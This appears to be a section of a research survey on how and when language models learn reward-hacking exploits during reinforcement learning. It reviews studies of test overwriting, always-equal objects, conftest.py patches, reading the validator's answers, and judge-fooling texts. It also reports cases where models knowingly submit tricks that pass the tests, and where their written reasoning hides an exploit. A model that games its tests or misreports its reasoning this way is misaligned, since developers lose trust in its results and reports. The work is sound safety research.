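EleutherAI expected a similar result from Djinn, its collection of programming problems with planted loopholes, but mostly didn't get it. It trained the 8-billion and 14-billion parameter versions of Qwen 3, and tried giving the models feedback on a first attempt, changing the mix of exploit types, and adjusting the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. In one published run, the gap between the rewards from the vulnerable and secure validators grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks in that run were genuine attempts to solve the problem that had bugs.

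The models did learn to hack when EleutherAI told them to look for exploits. The instruction didn't shorten any exploit or change any validator, so a preference for short exploits can't explain the difference. It most likely made the models try the exploits more often, either because they were now searching for them or because they no longer treated them as forbidden. EleutherAI left the instruction out of its main experiments because developers wouldn't normally give one like it when training a coding model.

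A difference between the two environments may explain why these models failed where the smaller Qwen3-4B succeeded. The same test-overwriting trick worked on all 992 LeetCode training problems, so every success made the model better at exploiting the rest. Djinn had only about 29 problems for each of its 26 types of exploit. If each exploit had the same 0.09% propensity on the problems where it works, a given exploit would appear about once every 113 steps in batches of 256 rollouts spread evenly over the types, compared with once every four steps when one exploit works on every problem. Success with one type would help with the others only if the model learned a general habit of looking for exploits.

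EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't form this habit easily. To test this, it used supervised fine-tuning to train four models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without the instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen 3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. So Qwen 3 32B could carry out many exploits that it didn't use unprompted. Qwen 3 4B was too weak at coding on these problems to be worth studying further.

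This makes inability a poor explanation for the larger Qwen models' slow learning, at least for the easier exploit types. EleutherAI doesn't report how often each exploit appeared before reinforcement learning or how many rewarded examples each run contained, so we can't tell whether the models failed to find the exploits or found them and didn't learn from them. A trained reluctance to cheat could also have kept their propensity to exploit low.

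### Accidental exploits before deliberate ones

EleutherAI then fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b on examples of exploits in a longer run. It saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and had most of the early ones attempt each test problem 64 times. The prompts contained hints about the loopholes but didn't ask the model to use them. EleutherAI says the tested exploit types didn't overlap with those used for training. But one passage of its write-up lists the test problems as the training data, which would make it less surprising that the model eventually used all the types.

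At the first checkpoint, about 10,000 attempts contained two exploits. One was the magic comment that turns off the tests. In the other, the validator hands over the expected answer if the solution's function accepts extra arguments, and the solution simply returns it. Four exploit types didn't appear until checkpoint 25 or later:

- importing a helper module in which the validator has stored the answers
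- climbing the call stack to read the validator's variables
- installing a debugging hook that reads those variables while the program runs
- supplying a validator function that approves everything.

Most of these are more complicated than the early types, but the self-supplied validator is an exception, since a function that always returns "true" takes two lines.

The absence of the late types at the first checkpoint is weak evidence that they were rarer than exploits in general. They accounted for 62 of the tasks, or about 4,000 attempts. If they were as common as exploits in general, at two in 10,000 attempts, we'd expect 0.8 of them and a 45% chance of seeing none. By checkpoint 15, the overall rate had risen to 0.45%, which would give about 18 in the same number of attempts. There were still none, so by then the late types were rarer than exploits in general.

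Supervised fine-tuning made the model more inclined to exploit in general, and simpler types of exploit mostly appeared before complex ones. Reward can't have caused this order, because the training didn't use any. If reinforcement learning had started from one of these checkpoints, it would have had mostly simple exploits to reward, even if it didn't favor them over complex ones.

The model's written reasoning may partly explain the order. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

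| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Median position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 98.9% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

Most early exploits look accidental, while later ones look deliberate. A programmer might write a function that accepts extra arguments without meaning to cheat, but is unlikely to climb the call stack and copy the expected answer by accident. Complicated exploits may therefore appear late because the model has to intend them. The sample at checkpoint 6 is tiny, though, and a model can plan an exploit without using any of the words on the list.

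### Estimating propensities too small to sample

To measure a one-in-a-million propensity to within a third by direct sampling, an experimenter needs about ten million rollouts. Importance sampling can reduce this number, because the experimenter supplies the opening of the model's reasoning and then corrects for how unlikely the model was to write it. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model would write opening $y$ itself, and $q(y)$ the probability that the experimenter's source produces it. If $E_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $m$ attempts is

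$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

For example, suppose the source always supplies the same opening, the model would write that opening once in a million attempts, and half the continuations end in an exploit. Each success then gets a weight of one millionth, and 100 attempts are enough to estimate that exploits with this opening occur about once in two million rollouts.

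The method needs openings that lead to exploits but that the model might write itself. EleutherAI took them from a second copy of GPT-OSS-20b, which it had fine-tuned on solutions that contained exploits but no reasoning. When this copy was allowed to reason again, its reasoning leaned toward exploits but still resembled the original model's. At the first checkpoint, five-word openings from this reasoning led the main model to exploit 4.1% of the time, and 100-word openings 18.6% of the time. But the model was much less likely to write the longer openings itself, so each success with them counted for less. Openings from another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, led to an exploit in less than 1% of attempts.

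EleutherAI could check the estimates against direct sampling, because exploits in this experiment were rare but not too rare to count.

| Checkpoint | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, the estimate fell a thousandfold while the true rate went up. By checkpoint 76, the estimate was above 100%, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the weights are.

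The early estimates were so low because the openings led to deliberate exploits, while most real exploits were accidental. Suppose the model exploits by accident in three of every 10,000 ordinary attempts, and the source supplies an ordinary opening only once in 100,000 draws. In theory the estimate is still correct on average, because an accidental exploit after an ordinary opening would get a weight of about 100,000. But that would happen only about once in 300 million draws, so an experimenter who makes a few thousand will almost certainly see only the deliberate exploits, which have tiny weights.

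If this explanation is right, the method should work better for exploits that can't happen by accident. For the four late types, the estimate at checkpoint 25 was 0.081%, close to the 0.099% from direct sampling, but by checkpoint 44 it was again too low by a factor of five. At the earlier checkpoints, no exploits of these types were observed, so the estimate couldn't be checked.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the early checkpoints to predict which exploit types would eventually pass 10%, and all six that did ranked above the ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from models EleutherAI had trained on other material, so the test mostly distinguished a model that was learning to exploit from models that weren't. Nobody has shown that the method can predict which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run.

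With a planted loophole, the experimenter often has better options. If the exploit is a single word in a fixed place, such as the tag at the end of a solution, the experimenter can read the word's probability directly from the model and average it over a few thousand solutions, without waiting for the model to write it. For the answer key, the experimenter can measure one step at a time. About 100 of 1,000 rollouts will list the folder above the working folder. The experimenter then starts 1,000 new attempts from those points, counts how many pick out the settings file, and repeats this for each later step. Six rounds of 1,000 attempts can estimate a one-in-a-million propensity, but only for the route the experimenter is measuring. If the model also has a shorter route to the answer key, the true propensity will be higher.

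### Why simple exploits come first under either hypothesis

Suppose three exploits take one, three and six steps, and a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right. With 256 rollouts per training step, a model with no preference for simplicity would produce the one-step exploit about 26 times in the first training step. It would produce the three-step exploit about once every four training steps, and the six-step exploit about once every 3,900. A model that did prefer simple solutions would learn the exploits in the same order. In both cases, the one-step exploit would probably become the model's usual solution long before the six-step exploit appeared. Most attempts in each group would then already earn the reward, so a successful six-step exploit would score barely above the group average.

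Comparing exploits with the same measured propensity only partly corrects for this. Few naturally occurring exploits are both long and common, and the propensity of rare ones is hard to measure accurately. Suppose two exploits each appear once in 640 rollouts, and one is much longer than the other. The longer one's true propensity is probably lower, because long exploits are usually rarer. If so, it will tend to start later in training, and length will seem to matter even after the correction. More sampling reduces this error, but the rarest exploits need the most samples.

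"Tuesday" and the self-supplied validator both have short descriptions but appeared late, so a short description isn't enough to make an exploit appear early. Testing the simplicity hypothesis requires the opposite case, an exploit with a long description that is common from the start. If it earned as much reward as a short exploit and still spread more slowly, rarity couldn't be the reason. Neither the secret words nor the overwritten tests included such an exploit.

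## Making exploits equally easy to find

If no long exploit is common from the start, an experimenter can make one common by fine-tuning the model on examples of it before reinforcement learning begins. This can raise the exploit's frequency from one rollout in a million to, say, one in fifty. The experimenter can do this for a short exploit and a long one until both appear equally often, then test whether the long one still spreads more slowly or becomes less common during reinforcement learning.

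The share of exploits in the fine-tuning data, or dose, isn't the share the fine-tuned model produces, so the experimenter has to measure the second by sampling the model. A long exploit also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If the model starts the answer-key exploit in 4% of rollouts and gets each of the six steps right 89% of the time, it completes the exploit in about 2% of rollouts. An early exit that the model uses in 2% of rollouts and always gets right succeeds equally often. But the answer-key exploit also produces about one failed attempt for every success, and training on those failures makes its opening steps less likely. A fair comparison needs a model that is about equally reliable at both exploits.

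### Fourteen exploits at three doses

Lyu and colleagues' model almost never produced an exploit by itself, so they seeded the exploits. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers to math problems, after replacing some of the answers with texts that a judge might mistake for a correct answer. They used 14 kinds of text, including "{", "True", "Thought process:" and sentences claiming that the answer is correct. They randomly split the 14 exploits into three groups and rotated the seeding doses among the groups, so that each exploit received each dose once.

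| | Starting model 1 | Starting model 2 | Starting model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (5 exploits) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Group B (5 exploits) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Group C (4 exploits) | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

This arrangement, a Latin square, keeps the dose independent of how readily a judge accepts an exploit. Outside an experiment the two can be correlated, for example when judges accept a format that the model already tends to use.

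The team trained all three starting models against four judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. Nine more runs used three judges that the team had held back to test whether the results would transfer, and three control runs had no seeding, for a total of 36. Before training, the team estimated each exploit's propensity from 4,000 sampled answers and its acceptance rate from 471 problems. The team counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of wrong but accepted answers rose by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

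Exploits took hold in 12 runs. In all 12, the first to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is propensity multiplied by acceptance rate. That exploit also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Acceptance rate does better on the broader question of which exploits take hold at all. For a random pair of exploits from the 24 runs with the first four judges, one that took hold and one that didn't, exposure ranks the two correctly 97.4% of the time, acceptance rate 93.7% and propensity 84.7%.

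Two of the judges trained the same three starting models, so comparing them shows the effect of acceptance rate with propensity held fixed. One was a small DeepSeek model, which accepted "{" on 13% of problems and "Thought process:" on 37%. The other was a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it, which accepted them on 63% and 61%. On hard problems, exploits took hold in all three runs with the verifier but in only one with the original model, although the verifier graded ordinary answers more accurately.

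The effect of dose alone was less certain. With the first four judges, exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. This increase was in the expected direction but narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). All nine cases came from four of the exploits, which limited how strong the result could be.

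#### From exposure to onset

For the first exploit to take hold in each of the 12 runs, the onset step $t$ roughly follows

$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

where $x$ is the number of rewarded exploits expected per step at the start, that is, exposure times 256 rollouts. An exploit with two expected rewards per step takes about 138 steps and one with four takes about 67. Doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait, as we'd expect if an exploit needs a more or less fixed number of rewards. The number isn't very fixed, though. The 234 to 804 rewarded occurrences before onset differ by a factor of more than three, partly because the exploits were already spreading, so they collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their starting rate.

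Exploits take hold more often on hard problems, where an accepted exploit stands out more from its group. This is clearest in 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty. In seven pairs an exploit took hold only on the hard problems, and in no pair did one take hold only on the easy problems. Early in training with the vulnerable judges, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted 14.7% of exploits on both kinds of problem, so they weren't easier to fool on the hard ones. In an experiment comparing a short exploit with a long one, neither might take hold simply because the honest task was too easy.

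### Two exploits at a time

The seeded texts made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in these runs, far more than would get in by accident, and all 14 exploits competed at once. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs in which exposure favored one exploit while acceptance rate or propensity favored the other, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows the results for each pair in two runs and the length of each text.

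| Pair | Exploit | Characters | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Onset in the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boast about "advanced algorithms" | 80 | 2.1–2.2% | 61% | 3.3–3.4 | 60, 50 |
| 1 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 62 | 0.4–0.6% | 90% | 0.9–1.4 | none, 70 |
| 2 | "{" | 1 | 2.5–2.6% | 69% | 4.3–4.6 | 40, 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 16 | 0.6–0.7% | 86% | 1.2–1.5 | 50, 170 |
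| 3 | Claim that theorems prove the answer | 62 | 1.4–1.6% | 90% | 3.2–3.7 | 60, 50 |
| 3 | Fake system notice | 72 | 1.9–2.0% | 30% | 1.4–1.6 | none, none |

The exploit with the higher exposure took hold first in all six runs, each time within the predicted range of steps.

Even this modest control over propensity was hard to get. A 2% dose gave the boast a propensity slightly above 2%, but a 1% dose gave the claim about theorems a propensity of only about 0.5%. The team had to drop another pair because exposure and propensity were higher for different exploits in only 55% to 66% of resamples of the measurements. Matching a short exploit with a long one will pose the same problem, and will probably be harder because the two propensities would have to be nearly equal.

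The first exploit to take hold didn't always last. Besides the three takeovers mentioned earlier, all with the first two pairs, another exploit began to replace the first in three of the team's other runs. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later exploit more often. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. Only something the judge accepts more often can then earn a positive advantage, and only if the model still produces it. So exposure at the start predicts which exploit a model will use first, but not necessarily which one it will end up with.

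In the second pair, a 16-character text replaced a single "{" both times. If training favors the shorter of the two at all, the effect was too weak to outweigh a 17-percentage-point difference in acceptance rate.

### Looking for an effect of length

Lyu and colleagues didn't grade their exploits by description length, but their results allow a rough check. If onset depends only on exposure, the onset step times the expected rewards per step should be about the same for every exploit. For the winners in the table, the products are 173 and 182 for the one-character exploit, 194 and 183 for the 62-character one, and 200 and 169 for the 80-character one. The products for the two longer exploits average only about 5% higher than those for the one-character exploit.

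This offers some support for the reachability hypothesis, but it is based on only six onsets. The team evaluated the model every ten steps, so each onset could be off by up to a quarter. The runs with "{" also used a different judge from the other four.

In the run where the team blocked the leading exploit and the boast replaced it, two exploits happened to be more closely matched. The claim about theorems started with 2.15 expected rewards per step and the boast with 2.04. The boast took hold first, though it is longer and the judge accepted it less often. A preference for shorter texts would have favored the claim, but this is a single run and the two texts differ by only 18 characters.

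Lyu and colleagues have published summaries of all their runs, so anyone could repeat the check with the main runs, for example by fitting onset to exposure and length together and seeing whether length still matters. Only a large effect would be detectable. Onsets scatter around the fitted curve by a factor of about 1.5, so if the 12 winners were split evenly between short and long texts, a delay of less than about 60% could easily be chance. For a related model, which estimates how quickly events occur, the team required at least ten events per variable. By that rule, exposure and length would need 20 events, and the main and two-exploit runs together have 18.

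The reanalysis should also use the runs with a judge called xVerify, which accepted each text on at most 0.4% of problems. Seeded exploits tend to fade when they earn no reward. If long texts faded faster than short ones in those runs, they would also be at a disadvantage in the other runs, even if training treated rewarded texts of all lengths alike. The family whose examples are 1,000 random characters, different for each problem, needs separate handling because its texts are long but its rule ("type nonsense") is short.

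Dividing an exploit's log-probability by its length would be a mistake, because what matters is how often the model produces the whole exploit. When the team replaced measured propensity with the text's average log-probability per token, the prediction became little better than guessing (54.3% of pairs ranked correctly). The log-probability of the whole text worked as well as measured propensity (97.6%). A 20-token text whose tokens each have a 90% chance appears about 12% of the time, less often than a one-token text with a 50% chance, even though its average per token is higher.

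All but one of these exploits are fixed texts, at most a few sentences long, that work unchanged on any problem. Fine-tuning had already taught the model each text, so reinforcement learning only had to make it more frequent. A reanalysis, however large, can therefore fairly test whether training lets long exploits fade after the model has tried them and been rewarded, but not whether training can teach a long rule that the model knows only in part, such as one requiring a different answer for each kind of task.

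### An exploit that spread slowly

An exploit may appear quickly but spread slowly, or the reverse. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured these two properties separately, calling an exploit more discoverable if it appears earlier and more exploitable if it spreads faster after it appears.

The CHERRL training environment has two judges. One scores an answer against a list of criteria for the task, and the other adds a bonus if the answer shows a particular habit, such as praising itself. Since the experimenters know which habit earns the bonus, they can track real quality and exploitation separately. They trained Qwen3-4B on general instructions and on health questions, with a bonus for one of four habits in each run. They used an odds ratio to compare how common the habit was in successful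 and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the habit was less common in the successful answers.

| Tasks | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly closing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Stock phrase such as "feel free" | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Words such as "empower" | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
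| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Friendly closing | | none |
| Health | Three-part format | | none |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a habit is found sooner when it tends to accompany good answers, because ordinary training then reinforces it too. This is plausible, but an odds ratio doesn't measure how common a habit is. A habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 can have the same odds ratio as one that appears in half of them. The comparison doesn't hold how common each habit is fixed, so self-praise could have emerged late because it was rare, because it was associated with poor answers, or both.

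The two runs without an onset are evidence against description length as the explanation. The friendly closing took off earliest of all on health questions but never on instructions, while the three-part format did the opposite. The same kind of habit earned the same bonus in both settings, so the difference must come from the tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely tried these habits in the runs where they never took off, and seeding them there would test that.

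The three-part format is the habit most likely to have been slowed by its complexity, because it spread slowly even after it had appeared. It took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of answers, while "feel free" went from 20% to 60% of health answers in 18 steps. To find out why, the team told the untrained model to use each habit and counted how often it succeeded in 300 attempts. It produced the stock phrases every time, the friendly closing in 98.7% of attempts, self-praise in 95% and the three-part format in 66%. The team concluded that the format was harder for the model to produce.

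So the model could produce the format, but not reliably. An exploit that fails a third of the time gets about a third less reward. That difference seems too small to explain why the format took nearly eight times as long to gain a quarter as many percentage points. But the model may have failed more often during training, when it also had to follow the user's instructions, some of which may have conflicted with a three-part answer.

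The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how quickly the three-part format spread. With bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format reached 20% of answers at steps 171, 171 and 169, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. "Feel free", by contrast, reached 20% at step 80 with the larger bonus, instead of step 139. If the bonus had been driving the format's slow rise, more than tripling it should have made some difference. The format may instead have spread because the ordinary judge scored structured answers higher, or through gradual drift. Wang and colleagues also trained a model without any bonus, and counting the three-part answers in that run would show whether the bonus mattered.

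It is too early to call this a simplicity bias, because nobody measured the description length of the four habits, and "use three sections" isn't obviously a longer rule than "praise your own answer". An experimenter could fine-tune the model until it could produce the format as reliably as the stock phrase, make both equally frequent at the start, and repeat the runs. If the format still spread more slowly, inability and rarity would no longer explain it, though a conflict between the format and the task still might.

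### Seeding with a few bad examples

Seeding can also happen by accident. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) uses a number puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that everything passes.

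The team trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. They then prepared models by fine-tuning them on a stronger model's solutions, as developers often do. OpenAI's o4-mini supplied about 16,000 solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't solve a problem.

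After this fine-tuning, models that had stayed honest began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached cheating rates of 80% to 90%. When the team removed the cheating solutions and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. The loophole and the reward were the same in both cases, so neither the exploit's length nor fine-tuning in general can explain the difference. The cheating solutions may have shown the model a trick it wouldn't have tried, weakened a reluctance to cheat, or both.

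Seeding didn't work on every model. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The models almost never cheated right after fine-tuning, so it would take a more precise measurement of their propensity to cheat to tell whether Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever tried the exploit or tried it without learning it.

For some models, the concentration of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. The team built training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. All three small models started cheating earlier when the share was higher. Llama 3.2 3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time at every share, even 5%, or 100 cheats. Nearly twice as many cheats had produced far less cheating when they were spread among 15,599 solutions.

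The examples also seem to have determined which exploit a model used. After seeding, Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat without seeding, always changed the target instead. The models also differ in size, so the comparison isn't clean, but it raises a concern for experiments on complexity. A model seeded with a long exploit may keep using it only because it never learned to try a short one that earns the same reward.

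Seeding one exploit can also encourage others. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with some of the tests visible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of cheats among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterward. Most of these cheats wrote the visible answers into the program, a different trick from the one in the examples. An experimenter who seeds only the answer-key exploit should therefore measure the model's propensity to use the early exit again before starting reinforcement learning.

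### Seeding with documents and prompts

Describing an exploit to a model may be enough to seed it, without any demonstration. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied whether learning to exploit coding tasks makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They either described the exploits in the prompt or trained the model on invented documents about them. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models and software that anyone can use.

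The coding tasks had three loopholes that let a model bypass the tests. It could use the early exit from the date task, return an object that compares as equal to anything so that every check against a correct answer succeeds, or add a settings file called `conftest.py` that changes how the test program reports results. Before reinforcement learning, the original models never used any of these exploits unless the prompt described them, so the experiment had to supply knowledge of them.

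In the prompted version, the instructions described the exploits and told the model not to use them. All four models tested (Olmo with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion) still learned to use them in most runs. For the larger Olmo model, detailed descriptions in plain English led to exploitation more consistently than subtle hints or complete code. The smaller Olmo model started exploiting earliest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt forbade it.

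For the other version, Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 documents, such as fake news articles, blog posts and research papers, that described the exploits. After training on these documents, the models mentioned the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But they hardly ever used the exploits in coding tasks, so a model can know about an exploit without being inclined to use it.

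This slight inclination was enough for both Olmo models to learn to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning, in both of their runs, without any hint in the prompt. Neither GPT-OSS model learned to do so from the documents alone. All four models learned when the team accidentally combined the documents with the prompt hint, so the reminder made the exploits reachable for GPT-OSS. Refusal training might account for some of the difference, because OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models, while the Olmo models started from an earlier stage.

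The comparison runs in this study closed the loopholes, which tests whether reward caused the change but not what knowledge adds during training. Testing that would require runs with open loopholes but no documents or hints. The study also combines the three exploits in its exploitation rates. Counting them separately would show whether the early exit, which takes one line, spread before the object that is equal to everything, which takes a short class definition. The team has released its models, so separate counts are possible, though the exploits probably weren't equally common at the start.

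Descriptions can have wider effects than an experimenter wants. In Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the documents alone increased bad behavior on unrelated tests before any reinforcement learning, which MacDiarmid and colleagues hadn't found in their models. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, Olmo 7B's written reasoning more often omitted an exploit that its answer used, so the reasoning is an unreliable record of whether the model was searching for one. This finding rests on two runs, and Golechha and colleagues don't claim that the penalty caused it.

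Documents can also make exploits less common. In earlier experiments at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents in which the company's model Claude often exploits its rewards and another in which it never does (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Neither set contained an example of an exploit. On tasks designed to tempt a model, a small version of Claude exploited its rewards 4.1% of the time before this training, 7.2% after the first set and 2.9% after the second. When a coding task showed the grading code, the first set raised attempts to overwrite the tests from 0.02% to 0.09%. That is still rare, but the model that learned to overwrite its LeetCode tests without any hint also started at 0.09%.

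An experimenter could in principle use the second kind of document to make a short exploit as rare as a long one, instead of making the long one more common. This would be imprecise, because Hu and colleagues' documents changed the model's general attitude to reward rather than the rate of one exploit, and the first set also increased deception and flattery. Training on either set made the model somewhat worse at programming, and the kind of later training that companies normally use brought test overwriting back to about zero. Training on a measured number of examples gives the experimenter more control when matching two particular exploits, and any general inclination to cheat that the examples create should at least apply to both.

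## Varying model capability and the amount of training

Seeding raises an exploit's propensity directly. Developers more often change it indirectly, by using a larger model or training for longer. People call both "scale", but they can affect an exploit in quite different ways.

The best-known early experiments varied scale but didn't separate its effect on finding exploits from its effect on preferring them. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in simulations such as traffic control. More capable agents, such as those with larger networks or more training, often scored higher on the flawed reward and did worse at the real task, sometimes after a sudden change in behavior. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against a learned reward and treated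 a larger reward model's scores as true quality. True quality rose at first and then fell as training moved a model further from its starting point. It peaked at about the same distance for larger and smaller language models, so size mattered less than in Pan's simulations.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Farias, 2026) added another variable, the amount of preference data used to train the learned reward. A formula combining this amount with the distance from the starting model fit the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%). More data makes a learned reward more accurate, so it changes the loopholes themselves. These studies measured the overall loss of quality, so we can't tell from them whether the models used long or short exploits.

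### Six things that people call scale

The table shows how each of six changes affects four quantities. One of these is the exploit's code length under the model's own probabilities, which is just another measure of how rare the exploit is.

| Change | Search | Model's own code length for the exploit | Skill at the intended solution | Willingness to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More rollouts per prompt | More attempts per update | Same at the start | Same at the start | Same at the start |
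| More training steps | More attempts in total | Shifts during training | Usually rises | Can rise or fall |
| Higher learning rate | Same number of attempts | Shifts faster | Changes faster | Changes faster |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the starting model | Attempts stay closer to the starting model's | Shifts less | Changes less | Changes less |
| Larger model | Can widen or narrow | Can rise or fall | Usually higher | Can rise or fall |
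| Different prior training | Can widen or narrow | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |

Adding rollouts per prompt is the cleanest test of search, because the starting model stays the same. In a run of 200 steps with 16 prompts each, an exploit with a propensity of one in 100,000 has a 40% chance of appearing at least once at 16 rollouts per prompt, and an 87% chance at 64. In the earlier example from Plyusov and colleagues, where half of all attempts earn reward and 1% do so through the rare behavior, the same increase reduces the share of groups that change the model without containing that behavior from 85% to 53%.

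Extra rollouts help much less with deep exploits. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of getting each step right, four times as many rollouts make up for only 0.6 of an additional step.

Training for more steps also adds attempts, but it changes the model as well. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming tasks with the three loopholes that Golechha and colleagues used. In one example, a model solved a sorting task honestly at step 20. At step 40 it returned an object that compares as equal to anything, and in its reasoning, it treated this as a valid answer. By step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. A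 model's propensity to use an exploit can therefore be very different at step 140 than at the start.

The number of different prompts matters separately from the number of training steps. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with AI feedback, repeated its training on a random 20% of the prompts, with other settings fixed, and found that reward hacking developed faster. Using fewer prompts also hurt results on new problems much more when the reward checked correctness than when it came from the hackable judge. A model may need fewer examples to learn a trick that works on every problem than to learn to solve the problems.

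A lower learning rate doesn't affect the first search, but each reward changes the policy less. In the softmax model, halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps an exploit needs to spread. A run could then contain many rewarded exploits and still end before onset. An experimenter might mistake this for a preference against the exploit.

#### What the penalty charges for

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the penalty for moving away from the starting model as a brake on exploration. The penalty affects rare exploits the most. To use a one-in-a-million exploit in every rollout, a model has to move at least 20 bits from the starting model, which is the exploit's code length under the starting model's probabilities. An exploit that starts at one in 100 requires only 6.6 bits.

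With a reward of 1 for the exploit, 0 for other behavior and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, ideal training multiplies the exploit's odds by about 22,000. An exploit that starts out in one in a million rollouts ends up in about 2% of them. Halving $\beta$ raises this to 99.8%. The penalty thus disfavors exploits that are complex in the trivial sense of being improbable, but it does not favor a short exploit over a long one that starts out equally common.

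These percentages also apply only if training finds the exploit, which is unlikely in a run of 76,800 rollouts. An exploit could therefore be absent from a run with a strong penalty because the penalty suppressed it or because training never found it, rather than because of its length.

### SimHack

Deng and colleagues studied several of these changes in 325 training runs with over 19.3 million rollouts. They varied the size of the Qwen3 model (0.6 or 4 billion parameters), the number of rollouts per prompt (16 to 64), the learning rate and the prompt order. They also varied the penalty but reported no results for it.

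Of the 325 runs, 305 used the loophole from Wong and colleagues, in which a model overwrites the function that tests its LeetCode solutions. The other 20 used a loophole called Lazy. Its prompts show a few example tests and ask for the most minimal code, and a solution earns full reward if it passes just those examples. A solution counts as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every other test, which excludes partly correct programs.

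Onset is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. If a run never reaches that threshold, Deng and colleagues record its last step as the onset. This makes the runs easy to compare, but it doesn't distinguish an exploit that would have reached the threshold one step later from one that never would have.

#### Rollouts and prompt order

Runs with more rollouts per prompt could reach onset earlier. Deng and colleagues explain that extra attempts make a rare hack more likely to appear and be reinforced. Every step used 16 prompts, so going from 16 to 64 rollouts per prompt raised the total rollouts per step from 256 to 1,024 without adding updates. This comparison is close to the test of search proposed earlier, and its result fits the reachability explanation.

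But it doesn't test a hard-to-find exploit, because the 4-billion-parameter model already tries this one every few steps at 256 rollouts per step. The extra rollouts probably did more to help an exploit spread than to produce its first instance. The experiment also didn't include a longer exploit that might have appeared only in the larger runs.

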